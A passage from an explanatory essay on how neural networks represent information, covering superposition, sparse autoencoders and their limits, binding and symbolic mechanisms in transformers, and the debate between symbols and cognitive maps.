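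The eight-unit code generalises, because whatever a later layer learns about the "red" unit applies to red shapes it has never encountered. The four-unit code is the most compact, but a simple weighted sum can't in general pick out the red things. The 16-unit code uses the most units, but it can represent a red circle and a blue square together, which the eight-unit code can't distinguish from a blue circle and a red square. This is the binding problem, which matters a great deal to the dispute about symbols. Generalisation therefore comes from composition, while the extra capacity comes from superposition, which makes a code less compositional. People often credit both benefits to "distribution", which is misleading.

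Olah's example also shows how linear probes can mislead. A probe for "red" would succeed perfectly on the 16-unit code by adding up the four units for red shapes, although nothing in that code stands for red in general.

### Features as directions

Most current work on language models starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that an activation pattern is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

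**x** = *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + *a*ₙ**d**ₙ

Here **x** is the activation pattern, **d**₁ is the direction for feature 1, and *a*₁ is the strength of feature 1, which is zero if the feature is absent. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each entry of **x** by the corresponding entry of that feature's direction and adds up the results. Every unit already applies this operation, the dot product, to its inputs, which is one reason to expect networks to store features as directions.

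The idea became popular in 2013, when Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors had consistent directions for properties such as gender and number. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". The probes for latitude and longitude, and the edits that removed grammatical number from a model, also fit the hypothesis. These results show that some features have directions, which is much weaker than the claim that all of them do.

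If the directions are at right angles to one another, each feature can be read without interference from the others. But a space has only as many such directions as it has dimensions, and a model with a few thousand dimensions presumably needs to represent far more features than that. *Superposition*, as researchers now use the term, means representing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that aren't all at right angles.

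### Five features in two dimensions

A plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other. Suppose a network represents five features in a plane, using directions of length 1 spaced 72° apart. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. The table gives the reading for each feature when only feature 1 is on, and when features 1 and 3 are both on at full strength.

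| Feature | Direction | Reading with 1 on | Reading with 1 and 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is on, the network can identify it by setting every reading below, say, 0.5 to zero. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the same threshold removes both of them and leaves only feature 2, which is off. Features 1 and 3 each read 0.19, because each adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 0.81 from the other's. Feature 2 reads 0.62, because features 1 and 3 each add 0.31 to its reading.

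A better threshold wouldn't help, because the sum of the directions for features 1 and 3 is exactly the direction for feature 2 multiplied by 0.62. The two situations produce the same activation pattern, so no later layer could respond to them differently.

This rarely happens, because most features are absent from most inputs. Few sentences are about coconuts, and fewer are about both coconuts and tax law. If each of the five features is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in about one input in a thousand. If each is on half the time, that happens in 81% of inputs, which is too often for the scheme to work. In 2022 Olah's group trained tiny networks on this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network with two dimensions kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were common. When features were rare, it kept all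 five and arranged them in a pentagon.

Features also interfere with each other much less in a large space than in a plane. Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions have a dot product of around 1/√*d*, which is about 0.03 for a thousand dimensions. If *k* other features are on at full strength, their interference partly cancels and totals roughly √(*k*/*d*). Ten active features in a thousand dimensions shift each reading by about 0.1, which a threshold can remove. A thousand would shift it by about 1, as much as the signal itself. The number of features active at once therefore matters more than the number stored, just as it did with the dots.

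### Getting the features back

If a model uses superposition, its individual units will respond to jumbles of unrelated things, and someone who wants to understand it has to find the underlying directions. The main tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on another network's activation patterns. It converts each pattern into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the pattern by adding up one learned direction for each strength that isn't zero. In a common version, training minimises

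‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ),

where **x̂** is the rebuilt pattern, the strengths can't be negative, and λ sets the price of using them. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using as little as possible.

For the pentagon, an autoencoder trained mostly on one feature at a time would probably learn the five directions. But when features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, producing the awkward pattern from the table, it would output feature 2 at 0.62 instead, because training favors a smaller total activation and 0.62 is less than 2. The method relies on the simplest explanation of a pattern being the true one, which is not the case here.

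In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the method on a single-layer transformer. They extracted thousands of directions from 512 units, including some that responded to Arabic script or to DNA sequences. In 2024 they extracted millions from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

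Later results raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained them on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that large ones shared only about 30% of their directions. The same year a Google DeepMind team reported that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes how an autoencoder behaves from whether another training run would reproduce its features, and good behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

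In the most direct test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) used artificial activations built from known features, so that the features an autoencoder found could be checked against the true ones. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while accounting for around 71% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong features.

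No one knows the correct directions for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines in which either the directions or their activations were forced to be random. These did about as well as trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting properties with a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

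This is a reason to doubt that a list of labelled directions is a list of what a model represents. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because the artificial data did contain the features and the autoencoders missed them. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment still shows that one direction had a specific effect on Claude, but we can't use the standard scores to determine whether the other directions on the list correspond to real features.

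### Features that aren't single directions

Sparse autoencoders may also struggle because they are designed to find features of the wrong shape. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around one circle and the months as points around another. A day's position on the circle has two coordinates, and neither means much alone. A system can find the day two days after Monday by moving two-sevenths of the way round, and it needs no special rule to get from Sunday back to Monday. Editing these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to such questions, so the models were using the circles to answer.

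The arithmetic works because the days are in order around the ring. Describing the representation as seven directions, one per day, that happen to form a ring leaves out that order.

In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more elaborate case. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes text in lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has used. They found that the model represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions. On a straight line, 40 and 41 would be hard to tell apart unless the line were very long, but a winding curve can keep the counts distinct in a small space. A sparse autoencoder breaks the curve into directions that are each active over a range of counts, and these ranges overlap. This is another example of coarse coding, and listing the directions as separate features would hide the quantity they jointly encode.

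These findings are evidence against the rule that each feature has one direction. They are still compatible with the broader view that a model adds separate parts together, because a circle or a curve occupies only a few dimensions and can be one of those parts.

The assumption so far, that a network has clean features even if they are hard to extract, may be wrong. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that ordinary training tends to split what should be one piece of information into several disconnected pieces, and to tangle those pieces with others that should be independent. They call the result a "fractured entangled representation".

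Their evidence comes from very small networks that each generate a single picture by taking a point's coordinates and giving its colour. Because the input is just a position, you can display what each hidden unit does as an image. Some of the networks had evolved on a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked. The researchers trained others by the usual method to produce the same pictures. The two kinds of network gave matching outputs but looked very different inside. Changing a single weight in the evolved network for a skull could open and close the mouth, while changing one in the conventionally trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any of its parts.

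This kind of disorder can stay hidden because two representations can match on everything observed and still differ under intervention, as *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) says in restating the hypothesis. A network might store Elm's position separately for questions about distance and for questions about roads, and answer both correctly until someone edits one copy. It is still a conjecture that large language models are like this. A network that has to reproduce one picture gains nothing from storing "mouth" as a unit, but a model trained on most of the internet is trained on the same facts in many settings and may gain a lot from storing them once.

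### Information in one place, influence in another

Most of the methods above look for directions that describe activation patterns compactly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead look for directions by their effect on the model's output. For each token in the vocabulary and each layer, they calculate which direction, on average over a thousand texts, most directly makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of rates of change it uses. Only a couple of dozen of these directions are strongly active at each point. The J-space consists of the patterns that can be built from so few of them.

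In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer component with an equal amount of the rugby one, the model said it had thought of rugby. Some link between the directions and the answer was expected, because the directions are defined by their effect on words.

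A further experiment deals with that problem better. The researchers took the model's whole pattern for a concept, recorded after the model was asked to talk about it, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Only 6–7% of the pattern's variance lay inside. They then scaled the two parts to the same size and used each alone to swap one concept for another. The inside part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they also stopped the outside part from re-entering the J-space in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

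A concept's pattern may be spread very widely, with a probe able to find the concept almost anywhere in it, while only a small share of the pattern has nearly all the effect for a particular purpose. Neither Hinton's definition nor van Gelder's covers this possibility. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. Most of what a model computes is therefore outside the J-space, in a form the lens doesn't detect. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic researchers did this work on Anthropic's own models, though they have also released readings for open models.

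According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to retrieve the capital, the currency or the continent. We would expect a symbol to be reusable in this way, but people also use a single point on a map for many purposes. The item is a pattern over many units, which doesn't favour either reading.

If the pentagon's five directions stand for Anna, Ben and three of their friends, the reading of 0.62 for an absent friend is a mistake. But if they stand for five villages evenly spaced around a lake, the pattern midway between villages 1 and 3 points to village 2, which really is midway between them along the shore. The vectors and the units that carry them are the same in both cases, so to find out whether they work as symbols or as a map, you have to check whether the rest of the network uses the angles.

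## Do networks learn symbols?

A network that adds a direction for Anna to a direction for Ben gets the same sum whether Anna loves Ben or Ben loves Anna. This is the binding problem from the coloured shapes example. Written sentences avoid it by using word order to show who loves whom. Since 1988, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about whether neural networks can represent this difference in an equivalent way, and whether a network that did would just be a symbol system built from unusual parts.

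### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, based their argument on two features of human thought. Thought is *productive*, because people can form an unlimited number of new thoughts from a limited stock of concepts, just as they can understand sentences they have never heard. It is also *systematic*, because abilities come in related groups, so anyone who can think that Anna loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Anna. A tourist with a phrasebook may know only one of these sentences, but a native speaker who understands one also understands the other.

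The classical explanation is that thoughts have parts. A mind that has concepts of Anna, Ben and loving, and a way of combining them, can think both that Anna loves Ben and that Ben loves Anna. It can also reason from the form of a thought, whatever the thought is about. For example, someone who believes that it is raining and Ben is late can conclude that Ben is late, by a rule that works for any two beliefs joined by "and". Fodor called this system of inner sentences the *language of thought*.

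Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks have representations, but thought connectionism lacked a commitment to representations with parts. A network might have one unit for the thought that Anna loves Ben and no way to represent the thought that Ben loves Anna. An engineer could add a unit for the second thought, but could just as easily leave it out. The hypothesis that the mind is a network therefore doesn't explain why anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

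*Systematicity redux* sets out a dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by building a language of thought out of units and weights, it only describes how to implement a language of thought and isn't an alternative to one. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists didn't take up the challenge because they considered the supposed regularities spurious. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) objects that connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

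The second half of the dilemma counts against connectionism as a rival theory, but not against the claim that networks have symbols, because a network that implements a symbol system has them.

### Binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky took up the challenge in 1990 with *tensor products*, which bind a name to its role by multiplying vectors. Suppose a network uses these vectors:

- Anna = (1, 2)
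- Ben = (3, 1)
- the role of lover = (1, 1)
- the role of loved one = (1, −1)

Adding the name vectors gives (4, 3) for both "Anna loves Ben" and "Ben loves Anna". The two sentences still have the same sum, (6, 3), after adding the two role vectors.

The tensor product of a name (*a*, *b*) and a role (*c*, *d*) contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other:

(*a*, *b*) ⊗ (*c*, *d*) = (*ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd*)

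To represent a sentence, the network binds each name to its role and then adds the results.

| Sentence | Name bound to lover | Name bound to loved one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna loves Ben | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Ben loves Anna | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sentences now have different patterns, and a later layer can recover each name. To find the lover, it takes half the sum of the first two values and half the sum of the last two. For "Anna loves Ben", this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is Anna. To find the loved one, it takes half the difference of each pair, which gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the values for Ben. The same method works for any name, including one that has never filled the role before.

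The disadvantage is that the patterns become large. If each name has 1,000 numbers and each role has 10, the patterns need 10,000 numbers. Nesting makes them longer still. In "Carol knows that Anna loves Ben", the four-number pattern for "Anna loves Ben" has to fill another role, which makes eight numbers, and each additional level doubles the length again.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised a more philosophical objection in 1990. Writing "Anna loves Ben" requires writing "Anna", but Anna's vector (1, 2) doesn't occur anywhere in (4, −2, 3, 1). They argued that an absent part can't cause anything. This seems too strict, since one weighted sum recovers Anna exactly, and a network that computes that sum can respond to Anna just as it would to a stored copy. The objection does show that being able to extract a name doesn't establish that the network uses it, so an intervention is again needed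 as well as a probe. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observed that several models had supposedly met the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether they had.

### What makes a system symbolic

To test whether a network is symbolic, researchers need a more definite standard than "it works like a language". Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum, who defended the language of thought in *The Best Game in Town* (2023), list six properties:

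- Complex representations have *discrete constituents*, separate parts that one can remove or replace.
- *Role–filler independence* means that a part remains the same whichever role it fills.
- *Predicate–argument structure* applies a property or relation to particular things.
- *Logical operators* do the work of words such as "not", "and" and "if".
- *Inferential promiscuity* means that many different processes can reason with the same representation.
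- *Abstract content* covers a category without the details of particular examples.

They expect these properties to occur together but don't treat each one as strictly necessary, so a system could be symbolic in some respects and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests, based on hybrid designs like Smolensky's, that whether the brain processes symbols could be a matter of degree.

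Role–filler independence is built into tensor products but not into transformers, so researchers have to look for it in a transformer's behaviour or internal workings.

### Tests of behaviour

Behavioural tests of *compositional generalisation* measure whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar parts. A combination that seems new may already be in a language model's vast training data, so researchers train smaller networks on artificial data that deliberately leaves some combinations out. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect when the test puts known words into familiar structures, such as using a noun as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. The same networks failed almost completely when the test required new structures, such as longer chains of phrases like "the cup on the tray on the table". Later work attributed some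 of these failures to accidental patterns in the test's answer format, and transformers did much better after researchers removed those patterns.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages. The network had to work out the rules of each language from a few examples. If "zib" meant a red dot, "gort" a blue dot and "zib nup" three red dots, it had to infer that "gort nup" meant three blue dots. On new languages, it matched human accuracy and made some of the same characteristic mistakes as people.

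Critics replied that the network fails on trivial variations, is sensitive to which meaning is paired with which label, and can't handle more repetitions than appeared in training. Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends on whether the aim is to model an ideal symbol system or actual people, who aren't perfectly systematic either. The comparison with people is a fair defense of occasional mistakes, but it is less convincing for the failure on repetitions, because someone who slips while counting to twelve can still have the rule for counting, while a system that always stops at eight seems to have a different rule.

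### Tags in place of products

In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models keep track of which things belong together by using what they call *binding IDs*. Given a text saying that Anna lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo, a model adds one abstract tag to the vectors at "Anna" and "Rome", and another to those at "Ben" and "Oslo". To answer a question about Ben, it finds the city with the same tag as Ben. The same tags would work equally well for any other pair.

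This is plain addition, which failed for "Anna loves Ben". It works here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. If the model added all four tagged vectors together, the total would be the same whoever lived in Oslo. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also say, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that this kind of binding depends on discrete slots. Separate slots keep the pairings distinct, as multiplication does in Smolensky's scheme, and they also let models like those Qin and colleagues studied bind names to family roles by addition.

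Symbol systems also need to follow chains of references. If a program states that *x* = 7 and *y* = *x*, you find the value of *y* by going from *y* to *x* to 7. Programmers call this *dereferencing*. In 2025 Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on artificial data of this kind. Millière and Buckner report that it developed specialised circuits that use its vector space as an addressable memory, in which one item can give the location of another. This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn to handle variables, though this one was trained only on that task.

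### Three kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues looked for symbols in ordinary language models. They gave Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, two examples of a pattern and the start of a third:

- *iac ilege iac*
- *ptest yi ptest*
- *ks ixe …*

Each complete line has the form ABA, so the answer is *ks*. Lines in other prompts had the form ABB. The tokens were random, so the model couldn't rely on having seen them together. The model was right 95% of the time.

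A transformer's attention layers contain many *heads*, each of which moves information between tokens according to its own criteria. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of head solve the puzzle in turn:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* link the last token in each example to the earlier token that matches it. They pass on the position of the match in the line, which gives the last token's role, A or B.
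2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the roles in the examples to predict that the next token should be, say, another A.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that fills role A in the unfinished line, which is *ks*.

The predicted role works as a pointer, in that it identifies where the answer is without containing the answer.

To test the first two stages, the researchers paired the prompt above with one that put the same tokens in the ABB pattern (*ilege iac iac*, *yi ptest ptest*, *ixe ks*). The right answer to both is *ks*. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced some heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on the second. If these heads carried only the identity of each example's last token, nothing should change, because the examples end in the same tokens in both prompts. If they carried the token's role, the model should now continue *ks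 ixe* as an ABB line and favour *ixe*, which is wrong for both prompts. The researchers measured how much each replacement raised the model's score for *ixe* relative to *ks*, and found a fairly small set of heads with this effect in the expected layers and positions.

They identified the retrieval heads with pairs of prompts that followed the same rule but had *ks* and *ixe* in the opposite order. With these pairs, replacing the outputs of retrieval heads should carry over the token itself. They also removed heads of each kind, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly every head in the model to lower the probability as much.

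Twelve other models were given the same test, with ten examples per prompt. Every model from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families solved the puzzles almost perfectly and had all three kinds of head. The older GPT-2 models did badly and had no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel found the three stages working in three model families well before a model had enough examples to be accurate. Transferring activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none.

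It is less clear that the middle heads carry a symbol. They are nearly the same heads that produce *function vectors*, compact codes for the task a prompt sets, and the correlation between heads' scores for the two roles was 0.86 across all heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that function vectors can support symbolic computation. The result could also mean that the heads carry an instruction such as "repeat the first item", which is more like a switch setting than a name that can appear anywhere in a sentence.

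### What makes the mechanism appear

Yang and colleagues studied large models that were already trained, so they couldn't find out what had produced these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on a shorter version of the puzzle. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two tokens of the next line, and the model had to supply the sixth token. Three heads in one early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads.

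Their main test swaps the role of the example's third token, which reveals whether the rule is ABA or ABB. They averaged the model's activations at that token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and separately over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever depends on the particular tokens and leaves the difference between the roles. They then added this difference to the activations at every layer for a new prompt, without changing its tokens. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the model then gave exactly the answer the opposite rule requires.

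This is a better test of role–filler independence than the replacements in Llama, where both prompts contained the same tokens. Here a difference computed from one set of tokens has to work on others. Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

| What they varied | Flip rate with least diversity | Flip rate with most diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | near 0% (200 prompts) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
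| Vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% (all of them) | 98% (none) |

The low flip rates of the models trained on few prompts are unsurprising, because these models had memorised their prompts and failed on new ones. But the models with 100 tokens and two rules solved new puzzles and still had a flip rate of only 5%. They had evidently found another method, which Li and Webb think relied on simple statistics of the tokens.

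For the last row of the table, Li and Webb tied some tokens to a single role throughout training, so that one token would only ever appear as an A and another only as a B. They then reversed these roles in the test. Every model did well on puzzles like those in its training data, even when all the tokens had fixed roles. With 100 tokens, however, the models trained on fixed roles failed the reversed puzzles. With a much larger vocabulary, models passed the reversed test at every level of bias, presumably because learning the rule was easier than learning thousands of separate associations. (The 98% for unbiased training is hard to square with the 5% for two rules, since the paper's training curves for the bias experiment also use 100 tokens. The two figures may come from different points in training.)

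The flip rate also rose sharply when Li and Webb kept training the models with 50 or 100 tokens long after they had become accurate. This late change resembles the one in the network that learned modular addition. A smaller transformer, with half a million parameters instead of 86 million, skipped the first phase. With only 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96% when it became accurate, while the larger model's was zero. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

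Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that might help it process symbols. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they gave each position in the sequence some weights of its own, and when they made attention use the same vectors for finding information and for passing it on. It averaged about 90% when they replaced the usual measure of relevance between tokens with a small learned network. They then trained a plain *multilayer perceptron*, which has no attention and takes the vectors for all the tokens joined end to end. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It showed the same sensitivity to bias and vocabulary, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy.

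Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, rather than architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. Their experiments support this for the features they removed, but the small transformer shows that network size also matters. The perceptron still received each token at a fixed place in its input and handled sequences of only one length, so the experiments didn't test whether it was productive in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. Li and Webb say they don't know how the perceptron implements its solution.

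A second task gave similar results for binding. After a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model had to answer "tall". Swapping the binding tags made the model give the other person's attribute in every test when no token had a fixed role, and in 44% of tests when every token had one. With only five tokens in the vocabulary, the rate was 23%. The perceptron and the transformer both reached 100% under good conditions.

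### A rotation instead of a pointer

Li and Webb's transformers applied the rule by rotating vectors, not by developing symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. By the final position, the model has stored the two tokens of the unfinished line in different parts of its activation space. In a simplified picture, the token in role A lies along an east–west axis, the token in role B lies along a north–south axis, and the output depends only on the north–south axis. For an ABB puzzle, the model leaves the arrangement alone and outputs the B token. For an ABA puzzle, it rotates the arrangement by 90 degrees, which brings the A token onto the north–south axis.

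Li and Webb tested this by training each probe on one rule, to detect whether the first token of the unfinished line was the right answer. In an ABA puzzle, that token is the right answer and also fills role A, so a probe might learn to detect either fact. An ABB puzzle separates them, because the first token still fills role A but is now the wrong answer. When they tested each probe on the other rule, probes in the first five layers tracked the token's role every time. Probes in the last five layers tracked the right answer every time, and those in the two layers between gave mixed results. This fits a gradual change from representing the role to representing the answer, whereas a retrieval head would fetch the answer from another position.

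Li and Webb think the missing heads might appear if models had to learn more rules and were less certain which one applied, but they haven't tested this. For now, their account of how symbols arise covers only the first of the three stages in Llama. Because each puzzle had just one example, the role of its third token corresponded exactly to the puzzle's rule, so a vector that flips the answer could stand for either "B" or "follow ABB". The version with ten rules makes a single two-way switch less plausible, but training still never required a model to use the same symbol in a different kind of structure.

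Both sides of the 1988 dispute can use these results. Fodor and Pylyshyn can argue that the same network is systematic after one kind of training and not after another, so being a network doesn't explain systematicity. A connectionist can answer that the diversity of what people encounter may explain it without a built-in symbol system. Yang and colleagues take a position between the two. They see their results as evidence against innate symbols, but also as support for the old claim that abstract thought requires symbols of some kind.

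### Are these symbols only within narrow tasks?

Solving ABA puzzles requires much less than a language of thought. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in letter-string puzzles about which letter comes before or after another, and in analogies that use synonyms or opposites. But different heads were important in different tasks, and the heads' scores on the word analogies had low or even negative correlations with their scores on the other tasks. This looks more like a strategy learned separately for several tasks than one symbol processor used for all of them, and it is the main evidence against inferential promiscuity.

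The symbols also aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and induction heads retained some information about the particular tokens. A classifier that learned to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was still over 98% accurate with entirely different ones, so part of the activation pattern carries the rule independently of the tokens. But the classifier's ability to ignore the token-specific information doesn't show that the rest of the model ignores it too.

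This remaining token information might help explain *content effects*, in which an argument's subject matter affects how well people or models reason about it. Someone may accept "All roses need water, tulips need water, so tulips are roses" less readily than an argument with the same invalid form but a believable conclusion. A rule based only on form would give the same result for both. In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggested that imperfectly abstract symbols might cause some of the content effects in language models. The later version leaves this for future work, and nobody seems to have shown that erasing the token information makes the effects smaller.

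If content effects show that language models lack symbols, they show the same about people. Fodor and Pylyshyn could attribute human errors to memory or attention and still hold that the underlying system is perfectly symbolic. The same defence is available for a language model, but it needs evidence of a separate system that is intact when the errors occur. The classifier's 98% is initial evidence of such a system.

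Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that we shouldn't expect perfect symbols in networks, because language doesn't have them either. English grammar usually allows only one of "is" and "are", but it allows both after "a group of students". Boleda looks instead for *near-discreteness*, which she defines as a small part of a network that is causally involved in handling one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. In one translation system, changing a single neuron turned the French for "supported" into the French for "supports". In another example, changing a single neuron turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from feminine to masculine, which also narrowed the meaning to political parties.

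Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded representations that can be combined into structures, which near-discrete neurons don't guarantee. A single neuron for past tense is a local representation, and a network could have thousands of those without any way to combine them. The tensor product (4, −2, 3, 1) has the structure they wanted, even though it is spread over all its units. Boleda acknowledges that her definition is fuzzy and reports that around 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated things. She emphasises the other 10%, because the network could have used those heads for several things too but didn't.

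Her best example for the symbolic view is a circuit in the same model, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others stop attention from going to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name. This procedure depends on the pattern of repetition, not on who Mary and John are. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads partly took over, so one can't find the symbol processor by removing one part. Other researchers found the circuit in a larger GPT-2 model, and found that some of its components are also used in a task about the colours of objects. That reuse is some evidence against the charge of narrowness, but it falls far short of showing that the model can use any concept in any line of reasoning.

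Researchers have studied logical operators much less. Boleda mentions a neuron, present in several separately trained copies of GPT-2, that responds selectively to negation. But she points out that negation is often more complicated than a switch between two values. For example, "not unhappy" doesn't mean "happy". A neuron that responds to "not" may usefully signal that a sentence contains a denial, but a logical operator would have to turn any thought the model can represent into its denial, including thoughts the model has never encountered.

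## Do networks learn maps?

Someone who knows the way to work only as a list of instructions (left at the bank, right at the church) is stuck when the road past the bank closes, but someone with a map can find another way. In 1946 Edward Tolman and his colleagues tested whether rats learn something like a map or only a series of movements. They taught rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and opened a fan of new ones. According to an article by the radio station WVAS (2013), rats that had learned only rewarded movements should have taken path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old path, while rats with something like a map should have taken a path like number 6, which pointed towards the food. The rats chose path 6 most often.

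*A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* points out that psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, that the evidence is less simple than it looks, and that some researchers want to drop the idea of cognitive maps. Tolman's maze had a lamp near the food, so the rats may have headed for the light. Delmore (2025) disputes the usual history in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, arguing that Tolman's celebrated 1948 paper on the subject continued an argument among behaviourists, who sought to explain animals through their behaviour, rather than renouncing behaviourism.

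Better evidence came in 1971, when John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported *place cells* in the rat's hippocampus. *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, by Guest and Martin, reviews research in which such a cell fires whenever the animal enters a particular area, from any direction and in light or darkness. Neighbouring cells needn't stand for neighbouring places, so the cells don't form a picture of the room. Williams instead locates the map in the connections between cells. Cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other and so fire together. In several models, the animal uses these connections to plan a route while standing still. In some of them, a wave of activity spreads from cell to cell, and the shortest chain of cells between the animal's location and its goal gives the shortest route.

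### What a map has that a list of sentences lacks

Philosophers disagree about whether maps are sentences in another form. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi treat a marker on a map as a predicate, so a dot attributes a town to the place it marks. Elisabeth Camp and Michael Rescorla think maps work differently. Rescorla argues that if a map of the district shows Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, it also represents the ground between them as having no other town. Sentences giving the four towns' positions would leave open whether there is a fifth.

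Camp argues that maps and sentences combine their parts differently. In "Birch is 3 km east of Alder", word order matters, but the distance between the two names on the page doesn't. On a map, the distance between the dots represents the distance between the towns. The parts of a map can still recombine, since anyone who can draw Alder north of Birch can draw Birch north of Alder. Systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn used as evidence for inner sentences, is therefore equally good evidence for inner maps. Maps handle logic badly, though, because "not", "every" and "or" are all hard to draw.

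For a network to have a map in this sense, the relations among its activation patterns have to carry content.

### Churchland's maps and the small cake

Paul Churchland holds that every trained network has a map of whatever it deals with. Matthew Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, explains this view in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, on the Blog of the APA. A network that learns to sort faces into male and female represents each face as a point in its activation space. Typical male faces cluster in one region and typical female faces in another, with exaggerated faces at the extremes and ambiguous ones near the border. The map can have hundreds of dimensions, and the distance between two points represents how different the faces are. For Churchland, concepts are dense regions of the map, and thinking is transforming one position into another. If a scarf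 hides part of a face, the network can still reach the right region, which Churchland calls *vector completion*.

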